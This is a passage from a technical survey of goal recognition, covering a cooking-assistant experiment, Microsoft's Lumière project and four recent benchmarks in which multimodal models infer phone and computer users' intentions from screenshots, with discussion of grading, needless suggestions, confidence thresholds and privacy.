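| Dialogue only (GOOD) | 56.7% | 13.4 |
| BALI, no questions | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small language model | 75.2% | 4.1 |
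| BALI with questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.9% | 3.1 |

Without asking questions, BALI guessed the dish correctly only slightly more often than the system that used only dialogue, but it wasted far fewer steps. It avoided waste mostly by choosing actions that suited several likely dishes. Asking about two questions per run, on average, made its guesses much better. The simulated cooks made no mistakes, though, and real people may give vaguer answers.

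BALI's accuracy with questions was lower when it received the list of 30 recipes (64%) than when it did not. This is surprising, since knowing the possible goals should help, and the two figures may not be comparable, perhaps because a free-text guess can match a recipe more loosely. The recipes were also familiar types, such as pasta and smoothies, that any language model would suggest, so the experiment is weak evidence about how BALI handles unusual goals.

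Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a physical robot. In one, a person who had asked for "something quick" began making a smoothie, and the robot started blending while the person still needed ingredients. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to process each step, which is slow even when the person and robot take turns cooking.

### Goals that nobody proposes

A proposer can still miss the true goal. In one Block Words problem, the agent was spelling "chump" in an order that suggested "jump" or "hump". Most people did not think of "chump" until the last step, and open-ended SIPS with two guesses did not propose it until then either. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability two steps earlier because it included every word from the start.

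Good–Turing coverage doesn't detect this problem. It estimates how often the language model's next suggestion would already be on its list, not how often the list includes what people want. If the model never suggests watering the plant, estimated coverage can still reach 100%, even when someone is picking up the watering can to do so. BALI also uses a language model to weigh the goals, so a wrong assumption about what people cook could affect both the list and the weighing.

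Adding a second language model may not help much if the two have the same blind spots. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 50 answers from each of 25 models to the same open-ended prompts. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models. They would all have come from one if each model's answers were distinctive. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also met the first study's threshold for similarity. It also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so asking a proposer for less obvious goals might help. Neither study tested predictions of a person's goal.

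A recogniser could also reserve some probability for "something else". If heating a pan suits every listed dish, then with the payoffs used earlier and a penalty of 0.1 for asking, the robot should ask whenever the probability of something else is above 2%. This gives the robot the reason to defer that Carey's robot lacked, but only if the evidence cannot reduce the reserve to nothing, as it might when a cook's cake looks like pancakes. The joystick system's 95% cap does not provide such a reserve, because the remaining 5% goes to other goals on the list. With these payoffs, a permanent reserve of 5% would make the robot ask every time, and one of 1% would never make it ask. The right amount depends on how often people want something that the proposer has missed, which neither Fu and colleagues nor Ghose and colleagues measured.

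## Inferring what a computer user is trying to do

Goals are in some ways easier to recognise on a computer than in a kitchen, because software can log every click and keystroke exactly. But a log of clicks is hard to interpret unless you know what was on the screen, and people use the same program for thousands of purposes. Early systems used models written by hand for each program. Most recent ones show screenshots to a vision-language model and ask it what the user wants.

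### Lumière and the Office Assistant

In the early 1990s, Microsoft researchers began working on how to infer a computer user's goals. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes prototypes that inferred what a user needed from their background, their actions and the questions they typed. The prototypes used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables, each with a table of its probabilities given the variables that influence it. One variable might be whether the user needs help with printing, and another whether they have just opened and cancelled the print window.

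Suppose 5% of users need help with printing at a given moment. These users have a 20% chance of choosing Print, cancelling and choosing Print again, while other users have a 1% chance. Seeing this sequence raises the probability that a user needs help from 5% to 51%. Lumière's calculation also included how useful its help would be. At 51%, interrupting is worthwhile only if help benefits someone who needs it at least about as much as the interruption harms someone who doesn't.

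This is the same use of Bayes' rule as in an assistance game, but no planner calculates the likelihoods. People had to decide which variables mattered and how they were connected. According to *Lumiere Project*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website, some of these choices came from Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software. The researchers also had to get Office programs to report what users were doing and design a language for turning those reports into variables in the network.

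Only part of this work reached the public. The component that interpreted typed questions shipped in Office '95 as the Answer Wizard. According to Microsoft's web page *The Lumiere Project*, the prototypes then became the basis for "components of the Office Assistant" in Office '97. Microsoft's blog post *More about learning from the past* gives the sequence print, cancel, print as an example of what the Assistant was meant to handle. When the user clicked on the cartoon character after those commands, it was supposed to suggest help with printing, which required a statistical model of the commands people used. But Salon (1997) reported that Horvitz played down the intelligence of the released version, which did no formal processing of natural language. The Office Assistant is therefore a poor test of Lumière's full design.

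### Folders and chemistry experiments

Fern and colleagues tried their hidden-goal model on a narrower problem, helping people find folders on a desktop computer. The hidden goal is the folder the user wants, and the assistant can offer shortcuts. They reported that the assistant substantially reduced users' effort with modest computation.

A shortcut to a parent folder can save more clicks than a shortcut to the most likely destination. Suppose three folders are equally likely, each five clicks away and inside the same parent folder. A shortcut to one of them saves four clicks a third of the time, or about 1.3 on average. A shortcut to the parent saves three clicks every time. Like the helper that opened doors for someone crossing a grid of rooms, the assistant can be useful without knowing the destination.

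Folder navigation is unusually easy to model because the file system already lists every possible destination and every route to it. Most programs have no such list. *Plan Recognition in Virtual Laboratories* (Amir and Gal, 2011) studies college students doing chemistry experiments on a computer. The students can repeat a step any number of times, switch between activities and try things to see what happens, so a fixed list of recipes would not cover what they do.

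Amir and Gal used a recursive grammar, a set of rules in which an activity can contain a smaller version of itself. For example, a rule might define a dilution as either a single pour of water or a dilution followed by another pour, so that it covers any number of pours. When tested on the students' data, their program inferred the students' plans and recognised processes such as titration. It also identified partial solutions and grouped the actions that belonged to a single error.

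Somebody has to write the grammar's rules for each activity, so it is still a plan library, though a more flexible one. It is mainly useful to a teacher who can't watch thirty students at once and wants to know what each of them did, even if the answer comes after class. An assistant that helps during the experiment needs a recogniser that keeps up with the student. Later recognisers for this kind of software ran much faster because they no longer guaranteed finding every possible explanation, and in practice they were often more accurate.

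### From screenshots to a sentence

A multimodal model needs no grammar, and it can describe a goal that nobody listed. Four recent works test how well such models infer what people want:

- Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *FC-MIR*, describe a system from the phone maker vivo that summarises recordings of a phone's screen and suggests what to do next.
- Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, test models on recordings of novices using programs such as Photoshop and Excel.
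- Chai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *PIRA-Bench*, test whether models can propose useful tasks from a stream of screenshots, and keep quiet when there is nothing to propose.
- Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Act2Intention*, use phone logs to infer what people have been doing and predict what they will do next.

| Work | Behaviour | What the model has to state | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
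| FC-MIR | 310 phone recordings, 260 of them made by an AI agent | A summary, an intention and suggestions | Experts gave intentions 90% of the available points |
| GUIDE | 67.5 hours of recordings from 54 novices | The immediate goal, from four options | 71% correct |
| PIRA-Bench | 100 series of screenshots, each with three user profiles | Tasks the user will want done | 28 out of 100 (people: 90) |
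| Act2Intention | 13,149 real and 59,362 generated intentions | Past intentions and the next one | Similarity of 0.50 for past intentions, 0.42 for the next |

In the simplest design, a program picks some frames from the recording and an image encoder turns each one into tokens. The model generates its answer from these tokens and a written prompt, which may name the application in use and the overall task. In GUIDE, the models received 32 evenly spaced frames from each clip.

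Processing evenly spaced frames can waste a lot of computation, so FC-MIR discards blurred frames and near-duplicates of their neighbours. It can also stitch overlapping screens from a scrolled page into one long image. In tests on 20 real recordings, keeping 57% of the image data produced summaries about as close to the correct ones as using all of it (a similarity of 0.76 against 0.77). Using only the final frame scored 0.70.

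Act2Intention converts a user's actions into written descriptions before inferring the intentions behind them. A vision-language model takes images of the screen before and after each action, with a red circle where the user tapped, and describes the action in up to 20 words. A second model splits the list of descriptions into consecutive groups, one for each intention, and names each intention. For example, it might divide five actions into finding a restaurant and booking a taxi.

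### Grading a free-text intention

Checking whether a recogniser has picked the right gem is easy. Grading a description of a goal is harder, because two correct descriptions can have few words in common, and all the ways of grading them have weaknesses.

The easiest method counts the words or phrases that the answer shares with a reference. One user in FC-MIR's recordings was looking for tickets to a concert by the singer Leon in Hangzhou. When the user went back to the app's home page, it showed a concert by JVKE, and a small model inferred that the user wanted to see JVKE. "Buy tickets for JVKE's concert in Hangzhou" is the wrong goal, but it shares six of its seven words with the right one.

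A second method turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The grade is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

similarity = (e₁ · e₂) / (|e₁| · |e₂|)

Embedding similarity gives credit for "order a ride" when the reference is "book a taxi". But the scale depends on the program that produces the embeddings, so Act2Intention's 0.50 and FC-MIR's 0.76 aren't comparable. An average similarity also doesn't show how many answers were good enough to act on.

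A language model can act as the judge. In FC-MIR, Doubao-1.5-vision-pro both wrote the main summaries and graded them. It gave its own intentions 57 points out of 60 and GPT-4o's 46. Doubao may have been better because the recordings were in Chinese, but a model grading its own output could also overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. On whether an intention was reasonable, its grades matched those of one human expert 67% of the time. The experts agreed with one another only 60% to 87% of the time.

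Yang and colleagues avoided these problems in GUIDE by using multiple choice. The novices said what they were thinking as they worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro used this narration and the video to write down each intention, then made up three plausible wrong answers. The researchers checked the results and kept 89% of them. The models being tested received the video without the sound. Multiple choice makes grading simple, but it gave the models an advantage that no assistant would have, because the correct answer was always one of the four options.

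### Naming the goal afterwards

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on GUIDE, choosing the right intention 71.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for GPT-4o and 43.8% for the weakest model. Random guessing would score 25%. In a stricter test, a model had to choose the right answer over each of the three wrong ones in separate comparisons. Claude's score fell to 65.4% and the weakest model's to 28.0%. Random guessing would score 12.5%, so even the weakest model used some information from the video.

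These are small goals. The clips average 25 seconds, and a typical answer is that the user wants to adjust the end date of a chart's axis. A model may identify that goal correctly without identifying what the chart is for.

FC-MIR's results look better. Four experts graded Doubao's descriptions of 30 recordings and gave them 96% of the available points for including every action and 90% for inferring a reasonable intention. But the researchers chose these recordings for their quality, and most came from an AI agent carrying out a clear instruction, with no reason to hesitate or change course as the novices in GUIDE often did.

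The errors in FC-MIR were mostly omissions. When a user searched for laptops costing between 500 and 900, one description mentioned laptops but not the price range. An assistant that acted on it could suggest laptops that were too expensive. Models also mistook the grey example text in an empty search box for something the user had typed.

Act2Intention has the most realistic data of the four. A smartphone manufacturer recorded 90 people over two months in 2024. Whenever they switched apps, a box appeared for them to enter a brief description of what they were about to do. Yan and colleagues used language models and a phone-operating agent to generate more than four times as much additional data, but tested only on the real recordings.

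Without training on these data, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly found where one intention ended and the next began 69% of the time, and no other model exceeded 25%. After training, two models with 7 billion parameters scored 100%. A simple rule might have done as well, because the recorder started a new intention at every change of app and the description of each action named the app. The untrained models had no information about this convention.

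Describing the intentions was harder. The best trained model reached a similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.32 for the best untrained one. Yan and colleagues examined the low-scoring answers among 100 correctly divided recordings and found that most were too general or left out details. When tested on 10 people whose data had not been used in training, the best trained model's similarity fell from 0.50 to 0.37, while another trained model's fell only from 0.49 to 0.45.

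Generated data helped but could not replace recordings of people. A model trained only on data from invented users divided the actions correctly 96% of the time, but its descriptions scored 0.35 for similarity. Adding the recordings raised that score to 0.49.

### Predicting it in time to help

All these results describe what someone has already done. GUIDE also tested models after they had seen 25%, 50% and 75% of each clip. Their accuracy rose as they saw more, which suggests that early guesses were often wrong. A quarter of an average clip is about six seconds. A model that needs the whole clip would often identify the goal just as the user achieves it, but it could still help with the next step if it knows the larger task.

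Act2Intention tests whether a model can predict what a user will do next from up to 50 of their earlier intentions, the time and a written profile. The best trained model chose the right category, out of about 120, 54% of the time, and 44% of the time for people it had not trained on. The best untrained model scored 49%. Phone use is repetitive, and Yan and colleagues did not compare these scores with predicting whatever each person does most often, so it is hard to tell how much the models inferred from recent behaviour.

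A model predicted a person's next intention with 50% accuracy when past actions were first converted into a list of intentions, but with only 8.5% accuracy when it worked directly from descriptions of the individual actions. The raw action lists ran to as many as 12,000 tokens, and most of the individual taps in them are little help in predicting what a person will do an hour later.

FC-MIR's suggestions show that a correct summary doesn't guarantee useful help. Experts gave its suggested actions 90% of the points for relevance but 59% for usefulness. They disagreed widely about usefulness, with one giving 96 of 120 points and another 48. When someone had searched for a particular down jacket within a price range, the model suggested looking for it in other shops' apps. Yang, Sheng and colleagues considered this less useful than suggesting another filter in the app the person was already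 using. Part of the difficulty is that the model had no information about the person beyond a short recording.

### Suggestions nobody wanted

An assistant that watches a screen all day will usually have nothing to offer. PIRA-Bench is the only one of the four works that tests directly whether a model invents intentions. Each of its 100 recordings contains about 32 screenshots, including irrelevant ones of idle scrolling or random browsing, and some recordings contain only irrelevant ones. In the others, the user may be doing several things at once, such as studying while chatting with a friend about dinner at the weekend. The model should then suggest booking the restaurant, adding the dinner to the calendar and summarising the course notes.

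The profiles act as a prior. If two people look at the same homes, under the benchmark the model should suggest an expensive purchase to a wealthy user and an affordable rental to a student. In Act2Intention, profiles raised one model's accuracy on categories from 53.1% to 55.5%. But a profile can mislead the model, for instance if the student is looking for a home for their parents.

Three people annotated each recording, and an intention counted as correct if at least two of them had written it down. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the models' suggestions matched. The final score multiplies a measure of how well the model found real intentions by a penalty for invented ones:

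final score = F1 × 1 / (1 + ln(1 + n))

F1 is the same measure as in the GRAIL tests, and n is the average number of suggestions in recordings where there should be none. Chai and colleagues report only the penalty, but n can be calculated from it. The table shows three of the four models they tested, each with and without a memory that tracks several unfinished tasks.

| | Precision | Real intentions found | Invented suggestions per recording with no intention | Final score |
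|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 83% | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with memory | 51% | 85% | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 70% | 1.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with memory | 53% | 79% | 2.3 | 25.7 |
| Seed 1.8 | 44% | 69% | 1.8 | 23.3 |
| Seed 1.8 with memory | 52% | 73% | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| People | 99% | 90% | 0.04 | 90.4 |

GPT-5.2 found nearly as many real intentions as people did, but mostly by making many suggestions. At the earlier penalty of 0.1 for asking, its eight needless suggestions would lose the user 0.8, when one correct action is worth 1. People made about one needless suggestion in 25 recordings.

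For each new screenshot, the memory adds a task to its list, returns to an old one, updates the current one or does nothing. It also deletes tasks that the user seems to have abandoned. This deals with the switching between activities that made students in virtual laboratories hard to follow. The memory raised every model's final score, but Gemini's output contained more invented intentions with it than without it.

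Irrelevant screens were the main cause of error. When Chai and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.2's precision with the memory rose from 51% to 92%, while the share of real intentions it identified barely changed. The models could interpret purposeful behaviour fairly well, but they also attributed a purpose to aimless behaviour. A system that assigns probabilities adding up to 100% across possible tasks has the same fault, unless it includes the possibility that the user has no task in mind.

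The human score partly depends on how the benchmark defines a correct answer. If the correct answer is whatever most annotators agree on, other people have an advantage over a model that makes a sensible but unusual suggestion. But this can hardly explain eight suggestions during idle scrolling.

GUIDE also tests whether a model can tell if the user needs help at all. About 66% of its clips show someone who does, so a program that always offered help would be right that often. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with 70%. It missed 22% of the cases where people needed help, and its published scores imply that it offered help in about 46% of the cases where they didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered needless help only about 2% of the time but missed 91% of the people who needed it, although it was the best at naming their goals.

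The models recognised frustration only 7% of the time and classified it as confident work 39% of the time. Someone who clicks repeatedly because nothing is happening looks busy. Lumière's example of a user printing, cancelling and printing again relies on the same kind of evidence, but a designer had decided in advance what that pattern meant.

When Yang and colleagues gave the models a label for the user's state, GPT-4o's accuracy at detecting the need for help rose from 50% to 88%. They take this as evidence that context improves assistance, but the label nearly determines the answer, because users needed help in 415 of the 416 clips labelled as frustration. A more informative result is that models chose the right kind of help more often when they were also given the user's goal. Claude's accuracy on that question was 62% with the user's state alone and 83% with the goal as well.

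### Acting only when confident

An assistance game needs probabilities for the user's possible goals, but GUIDE's models choose one answer and PIRA-Bench's produce a list. Act2Intention comes closest, because a language model gives each predicted intention a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system discards predictions that score below a threshold. If the user accepts a suggestion, a separate agent carries it out on the phone.

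Yan and colleagues tested this in a simulated phone. Their figures imply the following results for every 100 predictions:

| Threshold | Suggestions made | Tasks completed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 23 | 77 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 5 | 9 |

Raising the threshold prevents many more failures than successes, but even the most confident suggestions usually fail. Poor predictions are only part of the reason, because the agent completed only 47.6% of tasks even when it received the correct intention. If wrong predictions never led to success and right ones did so 47.6% of the time, about 73% of the predictions scoring at least 0.80 would have been right, which would make the scores somewhat overconfident. This estimate is rough because the most confident predictions may also have been the easiest to carry out. None of the four works tests calibration directly.

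The right threshold depends on how much harm a failure would do. A suggestion that the user can dismiss with one tap does little harm, whereas an agent that orders the wrong jacket does more. Act2Intention always requests confirmation before acting, but it makes suggestions when the user wakes the phone and has no way to detect whether that is a good time. Whether people find the suggestions useful has not yet been tested.

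### Speed and privacy

None of the four works reports how many seconds a model takes to infer an intention. In FC-MIR, shrinking the images from 512 to 384 pixels wide made inference 25% faster, while inference on images 886 pixels wide took about 2.5 times as long as on the smallest ones and was hardly more accurate. Act2Intention lists times of 3.6 to 6.9 for its phone-operating agents, without a unit. Chai and colleagues say only that people took 15 to 20 times as long as the models to go through the same recordings. It is therefore unclear whether these systems can keep up with someone working quickly.

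Continuous observation also intrudes on privacy. As early as 1997, Salon called the Office Assistant's monitoring "decidedly Orwellian", although it tracked commands within one set of programs. A multimodal assistant may see everything on the screen, including messages from people who never agreed to share them. Yan and colleagues warn that a deployed system could handle sensitive screenshots and long personal histories. They suggest removing private details before any image leaves the phone, storing data securely, and using training methods that keep personal data on the device. The FC-MIR paper recommends having users opt in and doing the processing on the phone.

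FC-MIR records only when the user starts it, which limits what it captures. But this also means it can't detect problems the user hasn't thought to ask about, and it has less history to work from. Suggestions based on a series of frames scored nearly twice as high for usefulness as those based on the last frame alone.

Running the model on the phone would avoid sending screenshots to a company's servers. This may not reduce accuracy much, since Act2Intention's small trained models beat much larger commercial ones on its tasks. FC-MIR also improved a 2-billion-parameter model by training it on 200 recordings, and tested it on apps it had not seen. But Act2Intention still used a large commercial model to describe each action, which is the stage that needs the screenshots.

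### What a symbolic recogniser would need

None of the four works includes a symbolic recogniser as a baseline, so they compare multimodal models with each other and sometimes with people, but not with plan recognition. The comparison described earlier, between landmark counting and language models, used blocks, trucks and cranes, for which PDDL descriptions already existed.

Screen recordings give a recogniser observations as images, but a planner would need them as actions, such as "set the maximum price to 900". Logs from the operating system or the app could provide some of these actions, as they did for Lumière.

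A planner would also need an action model for each application. For a shopping app, the model would specify, for example, that typing in the search box requires the search page to be open and sets the search term, and that a filter sets the price range. With such a model, a recogniser would be unlikely to make some of the errors in FC-MIR. It would count the price filter, because setting it would be a landmark of the goal of finding a laptop for 500 to 900. It would not mistake grey example text for a search, because the log would contain no typing action.

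Writing these models would take a lot of work. Act2Intention covers 52 apps, and an update can change any of them. Photoshop has far more commands than a shopping app, and many depend on what is in the picture. Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025) say in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* that relying on handcrafted models limits how well symbolic methods scale in changing environments. A language model might write some of the descriptions, as the small vision-language model in LIRAS did for mazes. But an app has many more rules than a maze, and most of them aren't visible on the screen.

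The set of possible goals is easier to supply for GUIDE than for the other three, because each question comes with four options. In one Excel question, the user might want to change a chart's end date, its start date, the interval between dates or the order of the rows. A researcher could describe this small part of Excel for a planner, then compare the planner with the multimodal models on the same clips. The planner would probably have trouble early on, because opening the axis settings is a step towards several of these goals and it could not distinguish them until the user changed a particular setting. A multimodal model might identify the goal sooner by detecting that the chart stops before the last task ends.

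Act2Intention's 120 categories would not work as a planner's goal set, because each goal must specify the facts that would make it true, and "shopping" doesn't specify any. PIRA-Bench is harder still, because the user often hasn't started on the goal. Chatting about dinner is not a step in booking a table and doesn't change the cost of a plan to book one, so the cost-difference method would find no evidence in the conversation, even with a perfect model of every app on the phone.
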